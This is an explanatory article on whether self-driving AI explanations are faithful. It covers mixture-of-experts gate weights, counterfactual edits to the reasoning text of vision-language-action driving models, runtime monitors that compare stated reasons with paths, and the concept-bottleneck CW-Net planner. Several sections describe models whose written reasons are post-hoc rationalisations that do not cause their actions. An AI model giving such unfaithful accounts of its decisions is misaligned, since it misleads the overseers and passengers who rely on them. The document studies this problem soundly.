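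It did not do so reliably for any of the four statistics, at any of the five layers, in any of the three models. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) likewise found that an expert's average weight in the Qwen model could be a very poor indicator of the effect of removing that expert, and that some of the experts the gate chose made the predictions worse.

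These are averages over many tokens, though, and a list of policy weights shows the weights for one moment. An expert's average weight could be useless while its weight for the current token was informative. Engmann and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they ranked the chosen experts by their weight for the token in question. The effect sizes below are the average difference in damage between removing the top and bottom experts, divided by the standard deviation of that difference:

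| Model | Averaged statistics, largest effect | Current weight, last layer | Current weight, largest in other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Qwen | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Engmann and colleagues count only the 0.23 in OLMoE's last layer as a real effect, and even that is small. If the differences followed a bell curve, removing the top-weighted expert would do more damage than removing the bottom-weighted one about 59% of the time.

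OLMoE's result of 0.23 is also less reliable than Engmann and colleagues suggest. They accept a result only if two statistical tests agree, so they rejected Qwen's 0.22. OLMoE's result passes the first test, but its p-value on the second is 0.019, above their corrected threshold of 0.01, so it should probably count as noise too. That weakens their argument that the control shows the method could have detected an effect in the averaged statistics. With 200 positions per test, small effects could be present in either model, and they claim only that no averaged statistic gave a reliably positive result.

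So the current weight, the kind a dashboard would show, did at best slightly better than the averages. One reason is that the models could often do without most of their experts. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight chosen experts, starting with those with the highest weights. The average loss of probability for the correct next token was about 8% or less in five of the six layers they tested, and about 35% in the last layer. Even there, the typical token was hardly affected, but in the worst 5% of cases the correct token lost at least 93% of its probability. In a driving test, an average would also hide cases like these, which matter most for safety.

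### Two studies where experts mattered

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) found much clearer effects. Their models represent tokens and experts as points in a shared space and choose the experts closest to each token. Each tiny expert detects one pattern in the model's internal numbers and adds one fixed pattern in response, which makes it easier to work out what the expert does.

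In one test, the researchers disabled the top-weighted expert in a single layer. With the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", this cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. In another test, they blocked experts they had already linked to a subject. Blocking one linked to time reduced the probability of time words by about 34%, and blocking one linked to places reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking randomly chosen experts had no effect.

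This shows that a top-weighted expert can matter for a single input, but not that higher weights mean more influence. Each layer has 1,024 experts and uses only about a dozen for any token, so a randomly chosen expert was almost certainly inactive already. The study didn't compare the highest- and lowest-weighted active experts, as Engmann and colleagues did. Blocking the experts associated with numbers and with linking words also had almost no effect, because the gate rarely selected them for the test prompts. The models are also very small, at 76 to 84 million parameters.

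Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, argue the opposite, that experts with low weights can be the ones a model needs. They argue that gates learn to favour experts for common patterns, so an expert that holds a rare fact gets a low weight when the fact comes up, and the model hallucinates. To find such experts, they removed each chosen expert in turn on tokens that the model predicted badly, redistributed its weight among the others, and averaged the damage. They then added a small bonus to the gate's scores for experts whose removal caused high average damage, and used more experts in some layers and fewer in others.

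On factual benchmarks, the average score rose by about 2 points for two models and about 5.5 for a third, with the same total number of active experts. For the Qwen model, the bonus alone gave 1.3 of the 1.9 points. But the evidence for any single "dormant" expert is indirect. Hu and colleagues measured its importance on tokens where the gate had selected it, and inferred that it would also help where the gate had not. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing the gate's selection with sampled alternatives for the same token. The gate's selections were noticeably worse on tokens where the model had low confidence.

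Removal tests on a driving policy can therefore miss a candidate that should have had more weight. The GEMINUS gate hardly ever used its Give Way candidate, so deleting it would barely change the driving. An engineer might conclude that the candidate was irrelevant to a crash at a junction, even though giving it more weight could have prevented the crash.

### What depends on depth

These language models differ from many driving mixtures most in what happens after the gate. Each layer of a language model adds its experts' outputs to a running total, which later layers process further. Engmann and colleagues found that experts with higher weights did tend to change their own layer's output more, at every depth they examined, although this result again uses averages for each expert. That relationship no longer held by the final prediction.

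The 2020 driving model has no layers after the blend, so the weak results from early layers of language models don't apply to it. An engineer can calculate a candidate's exact effect on the command, as in the worked example.

In Qwen and DeepSeek, however, the current weight did not reliably predict the effect of removing an expert, even in the last layer. Both models have shared experts that stayed active throughout, which might have reduced the effect of the removals, but Engmann and colleagues decline to name a cause based on only three models.

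Other driving designs are more like language models. Wu and colleagues pass the mixed features through a decoder, and Xu and colleagues' planner can choose new experts at each of its 100 steps. In these designs, removing an expert can also change which experts act later. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) found that accounting for these later changes improved predictions of an expert's effect in language models.

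If an engineer disables "stop", a second later the car is going faster than it otherwise would be. The gate then receives a different scene and may give the remaining policies very different weights. An exact calculation for one moment is therefore weak evidence of whether the car would have stopped before the crossing, so a test has to let the car keep driving.

### What depends on redundancy

Redundancy can occur at any depth, including in a mixture right next to the output, as with cruise and follow in the worked example. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that removing a single chosen expert from a language model did not reliably weaken the concept it was linked to, possibly because other experts compensated. The experts still matter as a group. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a companion to Ternovtsii and Bilak's paper, quite different gate arrangements gave equally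 good models, but disabling all the experts made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 14 to 24 times worse.

Driving mixtures differ a lot in how much they depend on their weights. Single candidates performed nearly as well as the full ARTEMIS planner, so its weights probably reveal little about what the driving depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets for a similar reason. The weights in D³-MoE pass this test because no fixed pair of candidates came close to the full planner.

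Which experts a gate chooses may also matter more than the exact weights it gives them. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested a language model with eight active experts. Keeping the gate's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity by about 50%, while choosing experts at random made it nearly 18 times as high. This result probably applies best to driving controllers that pick a few candidate policies from many. When a controller blends three policies that propose opposing actions, the weights can decide whether the car brakes.

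Most of this evidence comes from models with dozens of experts per layer or more, but a dashboard would show only a handful. *LaMER* (2026), a system that finds the object described by a phrase in a picture, has four. In its eight illustrated examples, the same expert had the largest weight. The weights were nearly the same in an example where the system's answer didn't overlap with the right object at all (30%, 15%, 50% and 5%) and in one where the answer was almost perfect (28%, 18%, 50% and 4%).

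## Turning weights into reasons in words

A passenger who sees "stop 80%" would probably prefer a sentence such as "I stopped because a pedestrian was crossing". Suppose a developer gives the car a language model that writes that sentence from the weights and the camera image. The sentence adds an object, a cause and an intention, none of which comes from the weights.

The object is the pedestrian. The list of weights has no entry for pedestrians, so the language model must have identified her from the image, and the driving network may not have detected her. The word "because" states a cause, since it implies that the car would have behaved differently at an empty crossing. "I stopped because" also implies an intention, since people talk about their own decisions this way. It suggests that the car noticed the pedestrian and meant to let her cross, but a candidate policy that turns scenes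 into brake commands need not contain that aim.

The four toy gates described earlier all showed "stop 80%" but responded to different cues. If the pedestrian stepped onto the road and the weights stayed the same, the language model would write the same sentence for all four, because it would get the same percentages and image. The sentence would be true of the gate that responds to the pedestrian and partly true of the gate that also responds to a shadow and the car's low speed. For the other two gates, it would be a rationalisation.

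### Tying the words to the controller

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to prevent this by connecting the text to the controller's internal state. They distinguished introspective explanations, which represent how the system's input caused its behaviour, from rationalisations, which a model can write from the scene alone. Their controller used visual attention, so it weighted the regions of the camera image before computing a command. A second network then wrote the explanation. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes three versions of it:

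- The strongly aligned version writes from the image features as the controller's own attention map weighted them.
- The weakly aligned version has its own attention map, but training penalises it for differing from the controller's.
- The rationalising version has no such constraint.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its usual form is Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the two maps' weights on region *i*. It is 0 when the maps are identical. If the controller puts 80% of its weight on a traffic light and 20% on a pedestrian, and the explanation network does the reverse, the penalty is about 0.83.

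Kim and colleagues trained and compared the networks on nearly 7,000 dashboard-camera clips from human-driven cars. People had annotated each clip with a description, such as "The car slows down", and a reason, such as "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". Aligning the attention maps generally brought the generated explanations closer to the human ones.

This result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the design might suggest. Kim and colleagues call the annotations "human rationalizations" of the videos. The annotators were explaining someone else's driving, so their reasons aren't evidence of what the network used, and matching them tests whether an explanation is plausible. Alignment also controls where the explanation network attends but not what it writes about what is there. If the pedestrian is standing in the shadow of the bus shelter, both networks can attend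 to the same patch of road, and the explanation network can write "pedestrian" when the controller used the shadow.

### Rewriting the reasons

Some newer driving models write their reasons before they act. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, and usually the car's recent motion, writes some text about the scene and what to do, and then produces a path. If *x* is everything the model takes in, *c* the text and *a* the path, then

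*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The path *a* can depend on the text *c*, but it can also depend directly on the scene *x*, so the text may have no effect on the path. An engineer can check by replacing *c* while keeping *x* fixed and seeing whether *a* changes. These models produce words rather than lists of weights, but the same kind of test can show that an explanation is a rationalisation.

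Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning and then continues with tokens that stand for movements. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, both from NVIDIA, write a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause, and a diffusion model turns the result into a path. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives an internal code rather than the text.

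They deleted the text, replaced it with dots of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a fixed template. One rewrite changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "Nudge right" and described the truck as being on the left.

Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly. To correct for that, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

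effect = *D*(*a*_edited, *a*_original) − *D*(*a*_paraphrased, *a*_original)

*D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the averages in metres on two sets of recorded drives:

| Model and recordings | Deleted | Dots | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
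|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text changed the output of AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with text that gave a different decision. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence had little effect, but changing its meaning moved the path by about half a metre on average and by 1.6 to 2.1 m at its end. That is 14% to 19% of the average effect of blanking the cameras.

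Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION but less clear for Alpamayo 1.5. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so edits with a fifth of its effect are not negligible. A well-trained model should also discount text that the cameras contradict. In the truck example, a car that followed the new sentence would steer towards the truck. The effect of these edits is therefore probably smaller than the model's reliance on its own text when the text and the scene agree.

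### Conflicting results for the same model

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond to edited reasons at all. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, and replaced the model's reasoning with five texts that contradicted each other. The texts told it to be cautious because of a pedestrian, brake for a red light, accelerate, turn left or turn right. They also hid the camera images, the car's motion history or both. They tested another driving model, OpenREAD, and two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B. The measure was whether the five paths visibly spread apart when drawn:

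| Available besides the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD | The two general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and motion history | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cameras only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | No effect | Some effect | Unusable paths |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect | Unusable paths |

Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative". They also write that the paths stay nearly identical whenever vision or motion history is available. This overstates their result for OpenREAD, which responded somewhat when it had only motion history.

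Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They also intervened on the reasoning and found it "strongly causal", and its influence depended on how visually prominent things in the scene were. They agree with Manalu and colleagues about ORION, calling its reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the action without affecting it.

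Of the three studies of Alpamayo 1.5, one found a strong effect, one a moderate effect and one no effect. The finding of no effect has the least support. It comes from one scene, and Chembu and colleagues judged it from drawings, where a shift of half a metre might be hard to see. Their scene came from nuScenes, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded events in the format that Alpamayo was built for. Oddly, the edited text had no effect even when it was the only information left about the scene. The text may never have reached the part of the model that produces the path. It must have reached that part in the test by Manalu and colleagues, because the path moved.

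Chembu and colleagues found broader evidence in the rest of their benchmark, where they asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what caused what in recorded scenes. A model's score on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its paths (a correlation of −0.1). The researchers also asked models to plan as if something had changed, such as a light turning red, and compared the results with 1,000 reference paths. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% and moved clearly in the right direction in only 16.8%.

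### Words that match the path without causing it

A model's words can match its path even if the words didn't influence the path. Suppose a driving network has an internal feature that rises when something blocks the road. When this feature is above 0.5, the text generator writes "slow down" and the path generator brakes, so the words and the path agree in every scene. But if an engineer changes "slow down" to "carry on", the car will still brake, because both outputs depend on the feature and neither depends on the other.

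Nguyen and colleagues found something like this in ORION, one of three models they tested. Its reasoning scored highest for agreement with its actions but had no causal effect on them. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning scored lower but did have a causal effect.

AutoVLA has a similar profile in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. They took the scenes in which a model's unedited text said it would go left or right, and checked which side its path ended on:

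| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's words predict its direction well, but replacing its decision hardly changes its path. The Alpamayo models' stated direction predicted their actual direction no better than chance.

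The Alpamayo figures may be too harsh, though, because the measure appears to ignore the shape of the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. Within the lane, the car moved left as described, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. But because the lane curved right, the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, which looks like a contradiction if the curve is ignored. Many of Alpamayo's statements may concern small movements like this one, which a bend in the road easily hides.

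When the words and the path have a common source, the words can also look more influential than they are. In a study that Yu and colleagues summarise, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that its path moved 5.3 times as far when its stated reason also changed as when it didn't. We would expect this result if the reason controlled the path, but also if serious disturbances changed both and mild ones changed neither. Researchers can separate these possibilities by editing the text alone, but not by disturbing the sensors.

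However, an explanation can be true without causing the action it explains. An investigator's report can identify the cause of a crash even though the report played no part in it. Similarly, when a language model writes a sentence from a list of policy weights after the car has braked, editing the sentence can't change the braking, but the sentence can still be true. To find out whether the pedestrian it names made a difference, an engineer has to rerun the scene without the pedestrian. Vision-language-action models make it natural to claim something stronger, that the car acted by reasoning in the words it displays. Editing the text is the right test for that claim.

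Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in a model's reasoning from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, which is encouraging, since text generated without regard to the images might well have done so. But the new path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the reasoning changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

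### Training the words and the action to agree

NVIDIA calls the reasoning text that its Alpamayo models write a "Chain of Causation". According to Yu and colleagues, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on Alpamayo-R1 to improve this reasoning and make it consistent with the model's actions. Chembu and colleagues report that, in NVIDIA's own tests, rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the paths less accurate, and that the reward for consistency was meant to prevent this.

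The results for Alpamayo 1.5 support part of NVIDIA's claim. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo-R1 they ran was trained without reinforcement learning, and Alpamayo 1.5 has the same design but was trained with it. The later model responds much more to the content of its text. The effect of negating the decision rose from 0.10 m to 0.60 m, while the effect of deleting the text almost disappeared. But the share of paths that ended on the stated side did not improve. Bends in the road distort this measure for both models, so they probably don't explain why it didn't improve.

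The training may also have made the model worse at causal questions. On those in CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5 got 36.9% right, while the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent got 70.6%. Random guessing would get 45.8%, although some of Alpamayo's errors may be answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for consistency taught the model to give only reasons that fit typical driving. This is only a hypothesis, because they inferred it from three models with different rewards and did not retrain any of them.

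NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026, but the newest version these studies tested is Alpamayo 1.5, from March. NVIDIA's researchers are themselves wary of verbal reasoning in general. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 papers in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. They call post-hoc rationalisation the core risk of models that describe the scene and their decision in words, because a separate planner may have produced the action. Their main example is ORION.

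In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The later version often drove closer to the recorded path even where its reasoning was no better or had got worse.

Their remedy is to reward each step of the reasoning during training. They applied it to a planner of their own rather than to Alpamayo. This planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, and then produces a path. A second network, called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that two of these items are consistent. It checks five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification directly to path. The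 quantity that training tries to raise is, on average,

−(path error) + Σ λ log *c*(*u*, *v*)

where *c*(*u*, *v*) is Pinocchio's probability that *u* and *v* are consistent, and λ sets how much that link counts. The logarithm penalises clear contradictions heavily. A probability of 90% costs about 0.1, and a probability of 10% costs about 2.3. (A further reward kept the text in the required format.)

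They trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 German ones:

| Training reward | Path error | All links consistent | Description fits scene | Manoeuvre fits path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Similarity to expert reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

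Pinocchio improved overall consistency by 18 percentage points over rewarding path accuracy alone, but path error rose by about 4%. It beat rewarding similarity to an expert's reasons, a method that Foutter and colleagues liken to NVIDIA's, by only 4 points, and its descriptions fitted the scene less often. The language model Gemini supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. On a sample of 100 texts, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

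They also had Gemini paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio both recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as 1.6 times the responsiveness, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three.

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that the planner acts on its reasons. Foutter and colleagues define a faithful policy strictly, as one in which the scene can influence the path only through the written steps. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", such a policy would have to turn right, whatever the cameras showed. They prove that a faithful policy would always pass their consistency checks if the checker made no mistakes. But a policy could also pass every check while computing its path some other way.

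### What a consistency check can still catch

A mismatch between words and path can be a useful warning even if the words had no influence on the path. If the text reads "stop for the pedestrian" and the path continues through the crossing, at least one of them is wrong. Yu and colleagues used 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, from a simulator that reconstructs real drives, to test whether a monitor could catch such mismatches while the car is driving.

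They first checked the text by itself. It was unreliable in 50 of the 150 cases, usually because it described the scene incorrectly, for example by placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. Texts about following a vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, and texts about changing lanes in 16 of 42. Of the 100 paths with reliable text, 26 did not match the text. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

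They then built three kinds of automatic monitor. The first converted the text and the path into manoeuvres from a fixed list and compared them, and its F1 score was 0.38. The second gave the text and the path's coordinates to a language model or similar judge, and scored between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the judge. The third also gave the judge the path's position relative to the lane, which prevented many mistakes on bends, and scored between 0.65 and 0.82. The best version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

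As a safety alarm, that version caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, while simpler safety monitors that ignored the text caught at most four. But it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so most of its alarms would have been unnecessary. Raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row would help. With a smaller judge, this increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but it also reduced the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. Speed is also an obstacle, because the model produces a new plan ten times a second and the language-model judges that Yu and colleagues timed typically took between 3 and 30 seconds per plan. A judge that only outputs probabilities took about 0.1 seconds, but it was the least accurate with the lane information.

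These results also depend on people having removed the unreliable texts beforehand, which nobody could do in a moving car. The other two unsafe paths matched their text, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. For example, a network that fails to detect a child can output "the road is clear" and a path that matches that text.

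## Making the decision depend on the explanation

Developers can also build a planner that must compute its decision from the explanation, so nobody needs to check afterwards whether the two match. The way this planner's parts are connected ensures that it meets Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness, so it doesn't have to learn to be faithful.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with a planner from the robotaxi company Motional and ran the result on a real car. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), draws on concept bottleneck models, which Batra (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, credits to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. Such a model first predicts concepts that people understand, then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. A bird classifier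 might output "red breast: yes, long bill: no" and then name the species from these answers, without using the photograph again.

### From scored paths to named concepts

Motional's original planner doesn't work from camera images. A separate perception module turns the sensor data into a description of the objects in the scene, and the planner then takes four steps:

1. It proposes 146 paths. A simple rule generates 143 smooth ones along the route, and a network trained to predict traffic adds three.
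2. It combines each path with the scene and encodes the pair as a list of numbers, *z*.
3. A scoring layer, *R*, turns each list into a single score for how closely the path resembles human driving.
4. The car follows the path with the highest score.

The candidates are paths rather than policies, but the car still follows the one with the highest score. The scores come from inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of expert driving. This method infers a reward from what the experts did, so developers don't have to write one.

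Kenny and colleagues removed the scoring layer and put two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, *C*, turns the numbers for each path into a score for each named concept, and a new scoring layer, *R*′, computes the path's score from those:

Original planner: score = *R*(*z*)

CW-Net: score = *R*′(*C*(*z*))

One version has eight concepts. Five describe the car's own motion (left, right, straight, stop and slow), and the others are "at an intersection", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to another vehicle" (within 3 m). Another version has ten, including "close to cyclist" and "close to pedestrian". The researchers trained only the two new parts of the planner. Half of the training target was to predict the correct concepts for recorded scenes, and the other half was to choose the path that the original planner would have chosen. As the car drives, a dashboard shows the concepts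 for the chosen path as percentages.

In simulation, CW-Net's driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. The original was competitive but weak from a standing start, where it covered 74% of the distance a human driver did and avoided collisions in 81% of runs. When it was following a lane or slowing down from high speed, it covered over 93% of the human's distance and avoided collisions in over 90% of runs.

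### What the guarantee covers

Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because the concept scores are the only input to the new scoring layer. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny says that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The guarantee is that if the scene changes but the planner proposes the same paths, each with the same concept scores, it will choose the same path.

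Policy weights offer no such guarantee when the model also has a context term, as the 2020 situational driving model does, because that term can change the action by itself. CW-Net has no such term. If it did, a path's score would be *R*′(*C*(*z*)) + Ψ(*z*), and training could move any share of the decision into Ψ.

This dependence also changes the effect of a mistaken concept. If a classifier that only runs alongside a planner outputs "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road, the display is wrong but the driving doesn't change. In CW-Net, the same mistake goes into the score and can make the car brake, in which case the display shows the error that contributed to the braking.

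Part of Rudin's objection to models fitted afterwards therefore doesn't apply to CW-Net, which learned to imitate another planner but then replaced it in the car. Still, CW-Net's concepts explain only the wrapped planner, and the original may choose the same path for other reasons. If Motional kept the original planner on the road and used CW-Net in the laboratory to explain the original's crashes, Rudin's objection would apply in full.

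The guarantee doesn't cover the whole decision. The concepts can't explain why a better path was missing from the 146 paths, why the perception module overlooked an object, or how safety software later changed the path.

Even inside the scoring layer, the percentages are hard to interpret. The layer is a small neural network, so a driver can't tell from "approaching stopped vehicle 70%" how much that concept counted, or whether it counted for or against the path. The planner also chose the path by comparing 146 scores, but the driver sees only the chosen path's concepts. If the rejected paths also had 70% for that concept, the choice may have depended on something else.

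### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran the system on a private track with a safety driver, who said aloud what the car seemed to be doing. They had not planned the situations they report, and in each one the driver's first explanation was wrong.

The car kept stopping shortly before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". The driver manually moved the car further from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car drove off.

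This is reasonable evidence that the parked vehicles held the car back, but it comes from the driver's experiment, not the design of CW-Net. For this concept, the researchers used a different version, in which the classifier ran in parallel with the original scoring layer and had no influence on the choice of path. They acknowledge that such explanations may be less faithful, but include them because they are simpler to add and often informative. The first of their three successes therefore shows that an explanation can lead a driver to the right test even without the guarantee.

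People also have to learn how to read the percentages. From the track data, Kenny and colleagues derived a threshold of 94% for "close to another vehicle" and 50% for "approaching stopped vehicle", so a reading of 90% would be unremarkable for the first but alarming for the second.

At another spot, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place, and its speed and the concept's probability followed nearly the same course as before.

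Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause but didn't show what the cause was. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner braked because it matched the situation to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but they don't identify what at that spot produced the match. As with the gates that showed "stop 80%", the driver knows which concept activated but not why.

This concept also may not have determined the choice, since "stop" and "slow" were in the same layer and could have done so. Batra notes that people can correct a concept bottleneck model's concepts by hand, so an engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for all 146 paths, recompute the scores and see whether the car would still brake. In the track tests, the researchers changed the scene instead.

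In the last test, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the weight of "close to cyclist" never reached 1%. A passenger would have concluded from the stops that the car was good with cyclists. Once the driver noticed the low weight, they began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

The researchers later found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup emergency-braking system had stopped the car.

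The driver was right to be more careful, but no one could have identified the fault from the low reading alone. On held-out recordings, the classifier was close to useless at detecting cyclists, so it would probably have shown a low percentage for any cyclist. A planner that did receive cyclists as input could also have slowed down for one through "slow" or another concept while "close to cyclist" stayed near zero. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* correctly reports that the display prompted caution and the investigation then established the cause, whereas MIT News writes that the explanations revealed the faulty configuration.

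The case also contradicts a claim by Tomov (2026), one of the paper's authors, who writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." That is true only of the planner's choice of path. In the cyclist test, which he describes a few paragraphs later, the car braked without any concept triggering it.

### Faithful, correct and useful

A faithful explanation need not be correct, meaning true about the road, or useful, meaning helpful to someone who wants to predict or repair the car. The track tests show the three coming apart:

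| Test | Faithful? | Correct about the road? | Useful to the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicles | Not guaranteed, because the classifier ran in parallel | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic cone | Guaranteed for the planner's choice | No, there was no stopped vehicle | Yes |
| Cyclist | Guaranteed for the planner's choice, but a backup system stopped the car | No, there was a cyclist | Yes |

The explanation beside the cone was useful partly because it was incorrect. A driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" and sees an empty road learns that the system has a fault. A passenger looking at a phone, or an investigator with only the log, can't make that comparison and might believe there had been a stopped vehicle.

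On recordings held out from training, the classifier's concepts were often wrong. Averaged over concepts and both versions, accuracy was 54%, precision 23% and recall 77%. The classifier found about three quarters of the cases where a concept applied, but more than three quarters of the concepts it reported were wrong. The F1 score averaged 0.31, but it was 0.82 for "slow" and close to zero for "close to cyclist". These results are hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

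Kenny and colleagues reply that they don't expect the problem to affect companies' best models, because better-trained planners should separate concepts more clearly. They also argue that low accuracy is informative. If CW-Net can't distinguish red lights from green ones, the planner may not have learned the difference, and that could be why the car runs a light.

Their second reply works well for the cyclist, whom the planner couldn't detect, but it is less convincing as a general rule. The classifier might fail because the planner has no information about red lights, because the planner has the information in a form the classifier didn't learn to extract, or because the training labels were poor. A driver who sees only a percentage can't tell which of these is the cause, and an engineer would need further tests to find out.

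### Information that the names don't mention

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of concept bottleneck models, describes their concepts as "ideally human-understandable". The word "ideally" is needed because the final layer may receive concept scores as probabilities rather than yes or no answers. Those probabilities can hold information about the right output beyond what the concepts' names describe. *Concept bottleneck models*, a glossary entry by the software company Ultralytics, calls this concept leakage.

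Take a toy CW-Net whose only concept is "approaching stopped vehicle". There is a stopped vehicle ahead, and the planner has two paths to choose from:

| | Brake | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer for the concept | Yes | Yes |
| Concept score | 91% | 90% |

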